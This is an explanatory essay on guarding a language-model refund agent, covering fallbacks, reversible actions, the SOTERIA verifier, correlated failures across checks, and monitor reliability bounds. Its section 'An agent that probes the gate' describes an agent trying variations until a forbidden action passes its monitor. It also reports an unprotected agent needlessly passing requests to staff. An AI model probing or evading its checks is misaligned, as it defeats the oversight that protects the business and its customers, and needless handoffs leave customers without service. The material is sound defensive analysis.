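### A simple controller for a language-model agent

*ADMITBench* (2026) notes that a version called Black-Box Simplex handles controllers whose internals are unavailable, so the model's opacity isn't the main obstacle. But *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers it an open question how to adapt such ideas to language-model agents, which fail through faulty reasoning and ignored procedures rather than broken hardware. A car's fallback can brake, but it is less obvious what should replace an agent that handles any request a customer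 can express.

The replacement does not have to do everything the agent does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Simplex requires the safe controller only to maintain or restore safety. The shop has at least three possible replacements.

A fixed workflow comes closest to the 747's control laws. The customer selects an order and an item on a form, a conventional program calculates the refundable amount, and the money goes back to the original card. The shop may well have used such a form before it had an agent. The workflow can handle routine returns, but not a parcel the courier left with the wrong neighbour.

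In a read-only mode, the agent can still look up orders and answer questions but cannot change anything. The shop can enforce this by revoking the agent's payment token. Read-only mode is a poor fallback if the fault is in what the agent tells people, because the agent can still give harmful answers, as Air Canada's chatbot did.

A human queue can handle the widest range of cases, but only a limited number of them. If the model's provider had an outage and staff had to handle all 10,000 of a day's requests at five minutes each, the work would take 833 hours, or more than 100 eight-hour shifts. The shop would do better to send routine cases to the fixed workflow and only the rest to staff.

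Sha requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of a case does not meet this condition, because the summary may contain the error that led to the block. The reviewer needs the customer's own messages and the order record.

The shop also has to decide when to switch. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says that the switching rule has to suit the system. The refund desk might switch after a second block in one conversation, or when payments in the past hour reach twice the usual amount. The shop can also reduce the agent's freedom gradually. Bensalem and colleagues propose adjusting which tools an agent may use and how many steps it may take before a checkpoint.

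None of these fallbacks can retract a false promise once the customer has read it, so the harness still has to check each reply before sending it.

### Undoing an action

The shop can also allow an action and reverse it if it proves wrong. There are several ways to make this possible.

- A transaction groups changes to a database so that either all of them take effect or none do. This would solve the coat exchange, because the cancellation would not take effect without the replacement. A transaction cannot recall an email or a payment that has left the database.
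- A staged commit records an action first and carries it out later. For example, the shop could approve refunds during the day and send them in an evening batch, so staff could cancel any of them until then.
- With delayed deletion, a deleted record disappears from view but the system keeps it for, say, 30 days.
- A separate backup is a copy that the agent's credentials cannot reach, unlike the one PocketOS lost along with its database.
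- A compensating action offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as asking a customer to return an overpayment.

The refund agent's possible actions differ greatly in how far the shop can undo them.

| Action | Type | What the shop can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add a note to an order | Reversible | Delete the note |
| Approve a refund for the evening batch | Reversible until the batch leaves | Cancel the refund |
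| Send a refund | Compensable | Ask for the money back, though the customer may refuse |
| Ship a replacement coat | Compensable | Pay for its return |
| Give wrong advice | Compensable if the customer has not acted on it | Send a correction |
| Reveal one customer's address to another | Irreversible | Apologise, but the other customer still knows it |
| Erase a record that has no backup | Irreversible | Nothing that restores the record |

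Whether an error can be reversed depends largely on the system's design. If the shop sends refunds in an evening batch, a refund is reversible for a few hours, but if the payment leaves at once, the shop can only compensate for it afterwards. Batching makes all 10,000 customers wait longer so that staff can catch about 50 forbidden refunds.

Undoing an action doesn't require anyone to recognise the error in advance, but someone has to notice it in time. A shop that checks its refunds every Monday gains little from holding each one for an hour. Like the wall in the car example, the evening batch is the point after which recovery is impossible, so staff have to act before it. For irreversible actions, the shop still needs a gate, or an agent without permission to take them.

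### Plans that guide the agent after a block

A blocked agent also needs a way to finish the task. *SOTERIA* by He, Desai and colleagues (2026), researchers at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, gives the agent a plan that a program has already checked. Before the agent can use SOTERIA, a model drafts formal rules from the company's policy and people check them.

1. A model writes a plan for the customer's request as a set of steps and the conditions for moving between them.
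2. A conventional program, the verifier, checks that every tool call in the plan has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every route through it obeys the policy.
3. If a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. If no plan passes every check, the system uses the best partly verified one.
4. The agent carries out the task with the remaining steps in view.
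5. A gate checks each tool call against the same rules. If it blocks one, the agent looks at the plan for a permitted way forward.

In one example, a plan to cancel an airline booking omits the required check that the passenger has not already flown part of the trip. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent touches the booking.

A plan can also include steps that a gate alone could not enforce, such as reading a file back after writing to it. The verifier can require every successful route to include this step, but the agent may still deviate from the plan.

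He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. They used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents broke none of the formal rules, and their average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative for each model and benchmark. The alternatives were an agent with no added protection, one with a model judge, and two with other rule-based monitors.

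| Model | Airline: best alternative | Airline: SOTERIA | Retail: best alternative | Retail: SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% |

These figures count a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a formal rule. If all completed tasks count, SOTERIA averages 47% and the best alternatives average 40%, so its advantage falls from 1.7 times to about 1.2 times. On Toolathlon, Opus completed more tasks without protection (30.2%) than with SOTERIA (18.6%), though it broke rules in many of them.

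The absence of violations also depends on the 98 rules. The gate enforced the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, so a gate that works correctly should produce a count of zero. The researchers corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The count would not include violations of any policy clause that they overlooked or translated wrongly. The plan checks also rely on each tool behaving as formally described.

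The main experiment attempted each task once. A smaller test used five runs, GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts. In that test, the success rate on the airline tasks was 50.8% with SOTERIA and 48.0% with AgentSpec, one of the rule-based monitors. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there were no violations in any of the five runs.

The gate provides the guarantee, because agents do not always follow their plans. When the researchers switched the gate off but kept the verified plans, Gemini still broke rules 22 times on the airline tasks. The plans mainly help an agent finish its task. Without protection, Opus often gathered all the information for a retail request and then handed the customer to a person. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with all of them under SOTERIA. This help raised the average cost of an airline task with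 Opus from 32 cents without protection to 80 cents.

In *SKILLSENTRY*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that guidance during a task helps. Their monitor compares an agent's actions with a written procedure and prompts the agent to plan again when it skips a step or repeats a known mistake. Across 15 kinds of task, this raised success rates by 24.1% on average. Giving the advice at the relevant step worked better than putting all of it in the initial prompt.

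### The cost of caution

Better recovery reduces the harm a block causes but does not remove it. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 requests a day and its checks wrongly block 2% of them, or about 200. If staff need five minutes to resolve each, that is nearly 17 hours of work, and the 50 correct blocks add about 4 more. Two people working eight hours each can clear 192 cases, so the queue grows by 58 a day. After a week, more than 400 customers are waiting, so holding a case for review is no longer a safe default.

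Stopping 50 forbidden refunds of 40 dollars each saves the shop 2,000 dollars a day. But if one in ten of the wrongly blocked customers goes elsewhere, and each customer lost would have brought in 100 dollars of profit, the shop loses 2,000 dollars a day in future profit and must also pay the reviewers.

The manager will hear from many of those 200 customers, while the losses that the checks prevented are much harder to see. The easy response is to loosen the checks. Raising a judge's blocking threshold, for example, reduces complaints but lets more forbidden refunds through. The manager might instead exempt refunds below 50 dollars, but the average refund is 40 dollars, so most would probably go unchecked. Some users switch the checks off altogether, as some do with Claude Code's permission prompts.

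Bloomfield and colleagues therefore treat overly strict guards as a possible cause of unsafe behaviour in the wider system, and recommend analysing false alarms and misses together when designing the system. They also warn that an attacker could trigger the fallback on purpose to make a system unavailable. At the refund desk, a few hundred deliberately strange requests could fill the queue for human review.

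As with judges, better tuning cannot make up for missing information. Wan and colleagues prove a limit that, for claims about missing parcels, amounts to

u ≤ α + δ

Here u is the chance that the gate pays an honest claim, α is the highest chance of paying a false claim that the shop will accept, and δ measures how well the available evidence separates the two cases. δ is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both cases and 1 if it always distinguishes them. If δ is 0 and the shop will pay at most 5% of false claims, it can pay at most 5% of honest ones. If delivery scans raise δ to 0.8, it may be able to pay up to 85% of honest claims.

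Even if a gate never blocks a legitimate refund, staff have to step in whenever the agent cannot recover from a block by itself. How much work this creates depends on how often the model proposes a forbidden action.

| Forbidden proposals | Blocks per day | Staff time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 25 minutes |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | about 4 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 500 | about 42 hours |
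| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | about 417 hours |

The shop pays no forbidden refunds in any of these cases, but only the first two are practical for a small team. In the retail results for SOTERIA, task completion similarly depended on the model. All four models had zero violations, but Opus completed 90.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.4-mini only 35.1%.

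## When added layers multiply protection and when they fail together

A shop can add a second check to catch forbidden refunds that its gate misses. Suppose the gate misses 1 forbidden refund in 1,000, and the second check, a model judge that examines whatever the gate allows, also misses 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only one forbidden refund in a million gets past both. With 50 forbidden refunds proposed a day, the shop would pay one about every 55 years.

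The calculation is right only if the judge misses 1 in 1,000 of the forbidden refunds that get past the gate. Whatever made the gate miss them may make the judge miss them too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten safety measures that each fail one time in ten. If the measures fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they all fail under the same conditions, they fail together one time in ten, so ten measures protect no better than one.

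### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, a method that long predates language models, several teams separately write a program from the same specification. The system runs every version and takes the majority answer, so if one version is wrong, the others can outvote it. The system can be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in 1986, in an experiment described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). Without discussing the task with each other, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile. Every program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values was wrong.

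Independence makes an exact prediction about such a test. If version i fails on a share pᵢ of the inputs, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇)

A similar calculation gives P₁, the chance that exactly one version fails. Two or more versions should then fail together on about 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁) inputs. Knight and Leveson observed significantly more joint failures than this. A later analysis traced most of them to a few types of mistake, mainly in the geometry the task required.

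### Cases that are hard for every version

The usual explanation comes from a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985, in which some inputs are harder than others and tend to be hard for every version. As Littlewood and Rushby summarise it, if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

The invented example of the shop's two checks shows how large the effect can be. Of every 500 forbidden refunds, 499 are easy to recognise, and each check catches all of those. The other one is hard to recognise, and each check misses half of such cases.

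| Type of forbidden refund | Share of the total | Each check misses | Both checks miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | 0.2% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Each check still misses 1 in 1,000 forbidden refunds overall, but 1 in 2,000 gets past both. The shop pays one every 40 days instead of every 55 years. The second check halves the losses, but multiplying the miss rates implied a thousandfold reduction.

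In general, let a(x) be the chance that the first check misses a forbidden refund x, and b(x) the chance that the second does. If the two misses are independent for any particular refund, then

P(both miss) = (average of a) × (average of b) + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if a and b tend to be high for the same refunds. In the example, the product contributes 1 in a million, and the covariance, which simple multiplication leaves out, contributes 499 in a million. The covariance is this large even though the two checks share no code and each miss on a hard refund is a separate coin toss.

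The covariance can also be negative. If the first check misses only wrong amounts and the second misses only wrong recipients, a refund with one of these faults can't get past both. Littlewood and Miller proved in 1989 that software versions built by deliberately different methods can do better than independent ones, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026). A database lookup and a judge that reads the conversation are therefore a more promising pair than two judges.

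### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to 23 models, running in five coding tools, and had each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Changing the programming language or the coding tool did not remove the overlap, and many pairs of programs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs.

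Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. Part of the task asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost on a straight line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Other failures came from the specification, which was ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

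Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. They formed all 17,296 possible trios of programs and let each trio vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

The averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so much of the improvement comes from outvoting a single bad program. Voting did little to correct the shared mistake. Within each language, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs, and the worst trio also failed on 419. Most likely, a trio repeats the geometric mistake when two of its programs share it.

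The acceptance tests could not have reliably screened out such programs. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

### Votes among twelve models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, which makes it a useful comparison because a single specification might be unusual. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests and about 20 edge cases per problem, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

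The average reliability of a single program was 0.88. A vote among three raised it to 0.90, and a vote among five raised it to 0.91. The five-way vote achieved only 0.44 of the gain that would have come from independent failures, which implies that independent failures would have raised reliability to about 0.95. When all five programs came from the same model, the fraction was only 0.24.

On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and on edge cases 72% did. The higher rate on edge cases is a safety problem because companies add a second check mainly to catch unusual cases. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. A company that gives one model three different prompts therefore gets much less than three independent opinions.

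Nogueira and colleagues' prediction for independent failures treats all tests within a category as equally hard. Some of the overlap in failures must therefore come from differences in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and some from tendencies the models share. Overlap from either source makes the vote less reliable.

Groups of five programs from a single model were more reliable than mixed groups (0.94 versus 0.91), even though voting improved their reliability less. A likely reason is that strong models supplied more of the programs in the single-model groups. Most of the twelve models were small or already old when the study appeared, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

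### Models that check other models

A judge and an agent do different jobs, so their errors might overlap less than those of two programs written for the same task. Direct evidence on this is more limited. Ghanem reports that Panickssery and colleagues found that model evaluators recognise and favour their own output, and that Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

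Nogueira and colleagues found something closer to the opposite for code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The tasks and measures differ, so both findings may be right. Neither shows how much the failures of a company's own agent and judge overlap.

Buying the judge from another company doesn't settle the matter. Ghanem points out that two organisations can be fully independent in management and finance and still license the same model, or use models trained on much the same public text. He proposes measuring the overlap directly. For the refund desk, his coincident-failure ratio is

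ρ = (judge's miss rate on the agent's own forbidden proposals) / (judge's miss rate on forbidden proposals from an unrelated source)

Suppose the judge misses 5 of 100 forbidden refund requests written by staff, but 20 of 100 proposed by the agent. Then ρ is 4. A shop that had tested the judge only on the staff's requests would expect 2.5 of each day's 50 forbidden refunds to get through, but 10 would. A ρ of 4 could mean that the agent and the judge share a blind spot, or only that the agent's proposals are harder to recognise than the staff's. In both cases, the shop needs the 20% miss rate to estimate how many forbidden refunds will get through.

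Ghanem proposes using checks of a different kind, such as a proof checker or a database rule. These do not share a language model's error patterns, so they restore independence for the types of fault they cover. A human reviewer who reads the model's verdict before forming a view can also lose independence. Ghanem acknowledges that one of his main claims, that models from the same background fail together when they build, defend and test software, is still a hypothesis.

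### A monitor that may be perfect

Multiplying probabilities does work in one important case, which Littlewood and Rushby worked out from the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The first relies on the 100,000 lines of code that nobody was willing to call free of errors. The second is hard-wired, does much less and uses no software. Engineers might plausibly argue that a system this simple has no design faults, although no regulator would accept this as certain.

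Littlewood and Rushby therefore measure the complex system by how often it fails and the simple one by how likely it is to be imperfect, where "perfect" means that it will never have a critical failure. They extend the argument to a simple monitor that watches a complex system, which is close to the shop's arrangement.

Let pA be the chance that the agent proposes a forbidden refund on a random request, and pB the chance that the gate is imperfect.

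1. The shop pays a forbidden refund only if the agent proposes one and the gate lets it through.
2. A perfect gate never lets one through.
3. For an imperfect gate, assume the worst, which is that it lets all of them through.
4. The chance of a forbidden payment is then at most the chance that the agent proposes a forbidden refund and the gate is imperfect.
5. Whether the gate is imperfect is a fixed fact about the program. It is the same for every request, so it gives no information about whether the agent will go wrong on this one. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

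P(forbidden refund paid) ≤ pA × pB

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the multiplication with two urns. One urn holds a ball for every possible request, coloured black if the request makes the agent go wrong. The other holds a ball for every gate the shop's programmers might have written, coloured black if the gate is imperfect. The programmers draw once from their urn, and customers draw from theirs all day. The colour of one ball doesn't depend on the colour of the other, so the probability that both are black is the product of the two separate probabilities.

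This result holds even if some requests are especially likely to confuse both the agent and a faulty gate, because pB is not a failure rate over requests. The assumption in step 3 already allows for such requests.

### One million refund requests

The shop receives a million refund requests in 100 days, and its agent proposes about 5,000 forbidden refunds. If the chance that the gate is imperfect is 1 in 1,000, the bound on the expected number of forbidden refunds paid is

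1,000,000 × 1/200 × 1/1,000 = 5

A judge that misses 1 in 1,000 forbidden refunds lets through the same expected number, but the two risks are very different. The judge's figures assume that its misses are independent.

| | Judge that misses 1 in 1,000 | Gate with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected forbidden refunds paid | 5 | At most 5 |
| Chance of paying none | 0.7% | At least 99.9% |
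| A bad outcome | More than 11 paid (0.5% chance) | Up to 5,000 paid (0.1% chance) |

The shop will almost certainly lose a little money with the judge and nothing with the gate, but with the gate it has a small chance of losing up to $200,000, at $40 a refund. The expected loss of $200 describes neither outcome well.

Most real faults would be less severe than the bound assumes. For example, a gate might handle card payments correctly but let through excessive refunds on gift cards. The shop can also limit the damage by having a separate program compare each day's payments with the order records. If the gate stopped working altogether, this comparison would reveal about 50 forbidden refunds on the first evening, and the shop could fix the gate long before the total reached 5,000.

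Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement for perfection and accept a "quasi-perfect" system, which may fail, but so rarely that nobody expects to see it happen. A reactor that needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years needs it 100 times, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failure in the reactor's lifetime. An unreliable model needs its gate more often, so the gate has to be more reliable. The refund agent's gate has to block 100 forbidden proposals every two days. For the same 99% chance over a single year, it could miss only about 1 in 1.8 million.

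### Evidence that the gate is perfect

The result is only as accurate as the estimate of pB, and the 1 in 1,000 above is an assumption. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple, thoroughly analysed software, and they use 1 in 100 in their example. They admit that nobody has much experience estimating such a number. Passing a test is weak evidence that a gate is perfect, since a nearly perfect gate would pass too. Most of the confidence has to come from a design small enough to examine completely and, preferably, a proof checked by a computer.

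A single observed failure invalidates the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the monitor. Changing the rules at the refund desk has a similar effect, because each new version of the gate is another draw from the urns. A shop that rewrites its rules every month draws 12 times a year. If each draw independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an imperfect gate, the chance of getting at least one that year is about 1.2%.

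Littlewood and Povyakalo showed that when both numbers are uncertain, one can "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the shop is 95% sure that pA is below 1 in 200 and 90% sure that pB is below 1 in 1,000, it can be 85% sure that the product is below 5 in a million.

The bound leaves out faults in anything the agent and the gate share. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for these:

rate of forbidden refunds ≤ M + pA × pB

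M is the rate of failures that come from shared mechanisms. At the refund desk, the main shared mechanism is the order database. If a bug causes a 120-dollar coat to be recorded as costing 210 dollars, the agent will propose a 210-dollar refund and even a perfect gate will allow it.

M can easily be the largest term. Assessors of British nuclear systems generally reject claims that the probability of a common-cause failure is below 1 in 100,000. If the shop used that figure as its M for each request, shared faults would cause an expected 10 forbidden refunds per million requests, twice as many as the other term. The shop would then have more to gain from improving its records than from improving the gate further.

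### An agent that probes the gate

Multiplying pA by pB is also valid only if the agent's proposals are unrelated to the gate's faults. That is a reasonable assumption for equipment that fails by accident, but not for an agent that keeps trying variations until one gets through, whether on its own or because a customer got it to. Such an agent makes more forbidden proposals because the gate blocks them, and once it finds a gap, it can keep using it.

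Littlewood and Rushby do not analyse this situation, but their derivation shows what would remain. Step 4 still holds, and it gives

P(forbidden refund paid) ≤ P(agent proposes one, given that the gate is imperfect) × pB

In the worst case, the first factor rises from 1 in 200 to 1, so the bound is pB and the agent's good record in testing no longer lowers it. Over a million requests, the bound on expected losses rises from 5 forbidden refunds to 1,000. The chance of paying none is still at least 99.9%, because a perfect gate has no gap to find.

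Nearly perfect gates lose the most protection when an agent probes them. Suppose a gate misreads only amounts with more than 12 decimal places. Ordinary traffic might contain one such request in ten million, so the gate would seem nearly perfect for years. An agent that tries unusual number formats could find the fault in an afternoon. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 similarly found flaws in a package service that had seemed safe with earlier models.

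The shop can slow a search for gaps in the gate by passing a conversation to a person after the gate blocks twice, though a customer can start a new conversation. It can also have the gate accept only one simple format for amounts, which leaves fewer places where a gap could be.

### The fuel warning on G-VATL

Littlewood and Rushby describe two aircraft incidents that show how a monitor can fail to help, or even do harm, when its own program has no fault.

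On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 (registration G-VATL) was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines stopped. The tanks that fed them were empty, and those for the other two engines were very low, although the aircraft had plenty of fuel in other tanks. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between the tanks. They compared their condition, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. Both had known faults that flight rules allowed, but the one rated healthier could not send anything over the data connection, so the pumps never received the correct commands it had calculated.

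A separate device, which served as an independent layer, measured the fuel and generated a warning when the level fell too low. The warning should have reached the crew, but the computer that displayed warnings ignored this device unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not count them as failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because a working fuel computer had better information than the separate device. The system's method of checking whether the fuel computers were working was flawed, and that one flaw disabled both the pumping and the warning.

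The investigators recommended that the separate device always be able to trigger a warning. Littlewood and Rushby would also monitor how the fuel is distributed, because a low tank is a late sign of trouble. Such a monitor could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight, probably with few false alarms.

A shop would make the same mistake if its gate checked only the refunds that the agent marked as risky. A risky refund that the agent misjudged as safe would bypass even a perfect gate.

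### The blank screens on Flight 903

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when an automatic reset temporarily blanked their main instrument displays. A monitor had triggered the reset after classifying one of the aircraft's data connections as faulty.

The monitor had done what its designers specified. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The rule, which worked in normal flight, failed in the emergency, when a false alarm was most dangerous.

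Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution here and suggest alternatives such as checksums, which test directly whether a message has arrived intact. They also argue that pB cannot cover this kind of problem. A program either obeys its rule perfectly or doesn't, but how well the rule matches the event it is meant to detect varies from case to case.

Suppose the shop freezes all refunds whenever requests reach five times the usual number, because a surge often means fraud. If the shop recalls a coat, thousands of honest customers will request refunds on the same morning. The freeze will work as specified and block them all.

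### Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guards

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for external protection because nobody can understand a large AI model as fully as aircraft designers can understand the software they are protecting. Makers of critical systems mainly try to avoid faults, and use fault tolerance as a second line of defence. Engineers can't rely on avoiding faults in an opaque model, so Bloomfield and Rushby want them to expect faults and guard against them. The claim that the whole system is safe can then be strong even if the assumptions about the model are weak.

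Engineers have contained other software in much the same way. Critical systems sometimes include commercial software or "software of uncertain pedigree", whose development nobody can inspect.

Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to assess the deployed system and its use instead of concentrating on the model, and to encourage or require external monitoring, diversity and fail-safe mechanisms where the risk is high. They also call aligning opaque models an intractable problem and say engineers should stop trying. That goes further than their argument supports. If nobody can prove that a model is safe, a company shouldn't base a guarantee on it, but a model that makes fewer mistakes is still useful. They accept this elsewhere in the paper, where they call efforts to reduce hallucination necessary but insufficient.

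### What the guard knows about the world

A guard has to predict what an action will do, so it needs a trustworthy model of the world, including the relevant facts and how they change. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, use self-driving cars to show why this is difficult. A guard built from conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything on the car's map of its surroundings. But the car builds that map with machine learning, and if the learned system fails to recognise a pedestrian, the driving system and the guard will both treat the road as clear.

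One solution is to give the guard a much simpler description. Automatic emergency braking needs little more than a radar and the physics of stopping, so engineers can analyse it thoroughly for a narrow task such as preventing forward collisions on motorways. But such a simple guard can also override a correct decision. If the car's main system correctly recognises an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the emergency brake detects only an obstruction and stops the car hard, which may cause a rear-end collision.

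Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a layer between the two. It could use machine learning to identify the box as a possible hazard early and move the car to another lane. The emergency brake guarantees safety, so this layer only has to reduce how often the brake is needed, and its designers can make a modest claim for it. Diversity between layers probably helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is hard to show how much in a particular system.

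The refund gate is in a better position than a car because it takes its description of the world from the shop's database. The recorded price of an order, or the amount already refunded, is close to being the fact itself, since the shop creates both the fact and the record. A delivery scan, however, is only evidence that the package arrived.

For open-ended conversation, nobody has a simple description to give the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that checking such output will often take more AI, and they want these checkers to be diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". The company then faces both earlier difficulties again, because it has to test the checker extensively and measure how much its errors overlap with the agent's.

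### Complement or replacement

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* takes the opposing view that external layers complement reliable models but cannot replace them. Bloomfield and Rushby come close to this view in their longer report. They contrast their own "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which seeks assurance about the model itself, and conclude that systems need both when a guard must use AI to perceive its surroundings.

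Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making models safe through training and design, and tentatively concluded that many of them would fail under the same conditions. Adding another technique of the same kind may therefore add little protection. They argue that a measure that fails under different conditions can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails with the others. They left external monitoring out of the comparison, but consider it promising because it differs so much from the techniques they studied.

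Aviation guidelines let a reliable monitor partly replace a reliable main component. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a system that needs Level A assurance, the highest grade, can consist of a main component built to Level C, two grades lower, and a monitor built to Level A. But Level C is still a demanding standard for conventional software, and the guidelines give no similar allowance for a component whose workings nobody understands.

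Under the formula pA × pB, making the agent ten times more reliable reduces the refund desk's bound from 5 expected forbidden refunds to 0.5, and so does making the gate ten times less likely to be imperfect. For a fixed limit on refunds, it is usually easier to gain confidence in the gate, because people can examine a few hundred lines of rules, while showing that an agent fails only once in a million requests takes 3 million clean tests. But if the gate turns out to be useless, the shop would pay 500 forbidden refunds with the better agent instead of 5,000.

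A capable model may also catch errors that the gate cannot. If the database lists the 120-dollar coat at 210 dollars, the gate will approve the larger refund every time. An agent that has seen the customer's receipt could notice that the prices differ and ask staff to check.
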